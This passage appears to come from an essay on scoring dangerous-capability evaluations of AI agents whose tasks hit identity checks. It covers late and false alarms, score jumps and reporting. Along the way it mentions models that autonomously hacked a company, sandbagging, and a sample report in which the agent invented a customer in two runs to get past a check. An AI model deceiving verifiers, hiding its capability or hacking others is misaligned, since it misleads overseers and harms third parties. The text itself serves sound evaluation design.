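On the ten-task suite, this policy would put the agent over the threshold under all four scoring options, since even the hard-failure range includes 50%. With 100 runs per task, the options would no longer agree, because the hard-failure range would narrow to about 46% to 49.9%, which excludes 50%. The extra runs would make the hard-failure verdict look more reliable, but it would still be doubtful because r would be just as unknown as before.

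Luettgau and colleagues use hierarchical models, in which results on one group of tasks inform the estimates for others. This helps when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points. But if the evaluator enters the zeros from identity checks as ordinary failures, they will pull down the estimates for tasks that have no check. The evaluator needs to treat those zeros as missing evidence about the agent's skill, or at least keep the tasks with identity checks in a separate group.

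### Late alarms and false alarms

An external check can hide rising skill for a long time. Suppose a developer releases four models, each better than the last, and tests them on the ten-task suite:

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Gated tasks, with an account | Hard-failure score | Granted-credentials score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 20% | 24% | 32% |
| Second | 60% | 50% | 36% | 56% |
| Third | 80% | 70% | 48% | 76% |
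| Fourth | 90% | 85% | 54% | 88% |

The second model crosses the 50% threshold with granted credentials, but under hard failure no model crosses it until the fourth. If the developer releases a model every four months, it loses eight months in which it could have improved its security and monitoring. At the rate METR estimated in November 2026, the length of software tasks that leading models can complete would more than quadruple in that time.

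The late alarm matters most where a low score leads directly to approval. Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and deployment if its assessment finds that the model has reached none of the capability levels. This is sensible if the assessment measures capability. But if Google DeepMind adopted a level for resource acquisition and tested it with hard failure, a model could get that approval because a bank's rules stopped it from completing a step.

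A dispute about a late alarm arose in July 2026, after OpenAI models autonomously hacked another company. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported experts' view that the models might already have crossed OpenAI's internal red lines. The case concerned hacking rather than identity checks, but it shows the danger of a late alarm, because the argument about the threshold came after the harm.

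A false alarm is the opposite error. Suppose every real seller checks identities, nobody will lend the agent an account, and the agent won't lie. Its real score is then 48%, but it scores 64% with a lenient mock. The developer might delay a useful model or spend money on safeguards against a route the agent can't use. After several such alarms, its staff may start to ignore the test.

How much an early alert matters depends on what it triggers. At Google, it leads to further analysis, and the company may adjust the alert level if the model is still far from the real threshold. If a model reaches a Critical level at OpenAI, the company may have to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

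An evaluator can compare the two errors if it is willing to put numbers on them. Let p be the probability that the real score is over the threshold, L the cost of a late alarm and F the cost of a false one. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × L, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Raising it is cheaper when

p > F / (F + L)

If a late alarm does nine times as much harm as a false one, the evaluator should raise the alarm whenever p is above 10%. For the example agent working alone, p is mostly the probability that r is above 0.07. An evaluator who thinks there is a 30% chance of that should raise the alarm, even though they think the agent is probably below the threshold.

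The costs are hard to estimate, and someone who wants a particular verdict can pick numbers that produce it. Still, the formula supports using the granted-credentials score for an early alert, which only prompts a closer look, and asking for better evidence about the check before a step as expensive as a halt. OpenAI takes a similar approach to sandbagging, where a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. If OpenAI can't overcome the sandbagging, it uses a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

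A developer can still count the identity check as a barrier at the next stage, when it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. All three companies assess this risk separately from the model's capabilities, though the safeguards they discuss are mostly their own, such as monitoring.

### Jumps without a new model

A hard-failure score can change while the model stays the same. If one of the four sellers in the suite drops its identity check, and the third model completes that task 70% of the time, its score rises from 48% to 55%. If somebody lends the model accounts for all four, its score rises to 76%. If a new law instead added a check to one of the six ordinary tasks, the score would fall to 40% and the model would look safer. The granted-credentials score would probably change much less, because it never depended on the check.

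Developers leave a margin below their thresholds to allow for progress between assessments. Google DeepMind, for example, sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels. A margin wide enough for gradual progress may be too narrow for a sudden jump in score. Suppose the evaluator in the example sets an alert at 40%. The second model scores 36% under hard failure and raises no alert. When a person lends it accounts, its score rises to 56%, passing the alert and the threshold at once.

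The developer might not notice if a cloud provider stopped asking for passports. Google decides whether to reassess a later version of a model mainly by whether it has meaningful new capabilities. OpenAI reassesses when deployment conditions change significantly, for example when it releases a model's weights. The cloud provider's change fits neither criterion well, although Google also monitors its models after release and considers information from outside its own tests.

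When OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. That is a better place to record this dependence, and a developer that relies on identity checks could list the sellers there.

A jump in scores can also mislead people who track progress. If the newest model scores 20 points higher than the last one, part of the rise might come from a seller changing its rules. The evaluator can check by rerunning the old model under the new conditions. If its score has also risen, some of the jump comes from changes in the market.

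### What a report has to state

To check a verdict, a reader needs separate results for gated and ordinary tasks, and the rule used to combine them. Anthropic already requires its Risk Reports to describe the threat models, the evaluations and their results. The required contents don't specifically include how a test scores obstacles that the model cannot pass honestly.

Here is what a report on the ten-task suite might contain, with invented details that match the earlier scores:

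| Fact to report | Entry for the example suite |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An honest agent working alone. A second result covers a person who lends it verified accounts. |
| Threshold | An average success rate of 50% or more on ten equally weighted tasks |
| Tasks with an identity check | Four of the ten. Each offers one seller, so a refused agent cannot look elsewhere. |
| Runs and attempts | Ten runs of each ordinary task, and ten of each gated task under each of three scoring options. One attempt per run. |
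| Ordinary tasks | 48 successes in 60 runs |
| Gated tasks, hard failure | 0 successes in 40 runs. The agent reached the check in 36. It asked for a person in 31, gave up in 3 and invented a customer in 2. |
| Gated tasks, mock verifier | 16 successes in 40 runs. The mock approved 21 of 36 applications. Nobody has compared it with a real service. |
| Gated tasks, granted credentials | 28 successes in 40 runs. The evaluator supplied an account at the check, and the login worked in all 36 runs that got that far. |
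| Suite scores, with 95% ranges | Hard failure 48% (42–54%), mock verifier 64% (55–73%), granted credentials 76% (68–84%), gated tasks dropped 80% (70–90%) |
| Not measured | How often a refused agent finds another seller. If it does so about 7% of the time or more, the unaided score reaches 50%. |
| Date and conditions | The evaluator confirmed the sellers' checks on 1 December 2026 and will repeat the test if any of them changes. |
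| Verdict | Over the threshold with lent accounts. Unresolved for an agent working alone. |

The two runs with an invented customer also need a separate note about conduct.

A reader who disagrees with the verdict can recalculate it from these entries. For example, if they have evidence that refused agents find another seller 20% of the time, the unaided score becomes 0.48 + 0.28 × 0.2, or about 54%, and they could argue that the agent is over the threshold without help.
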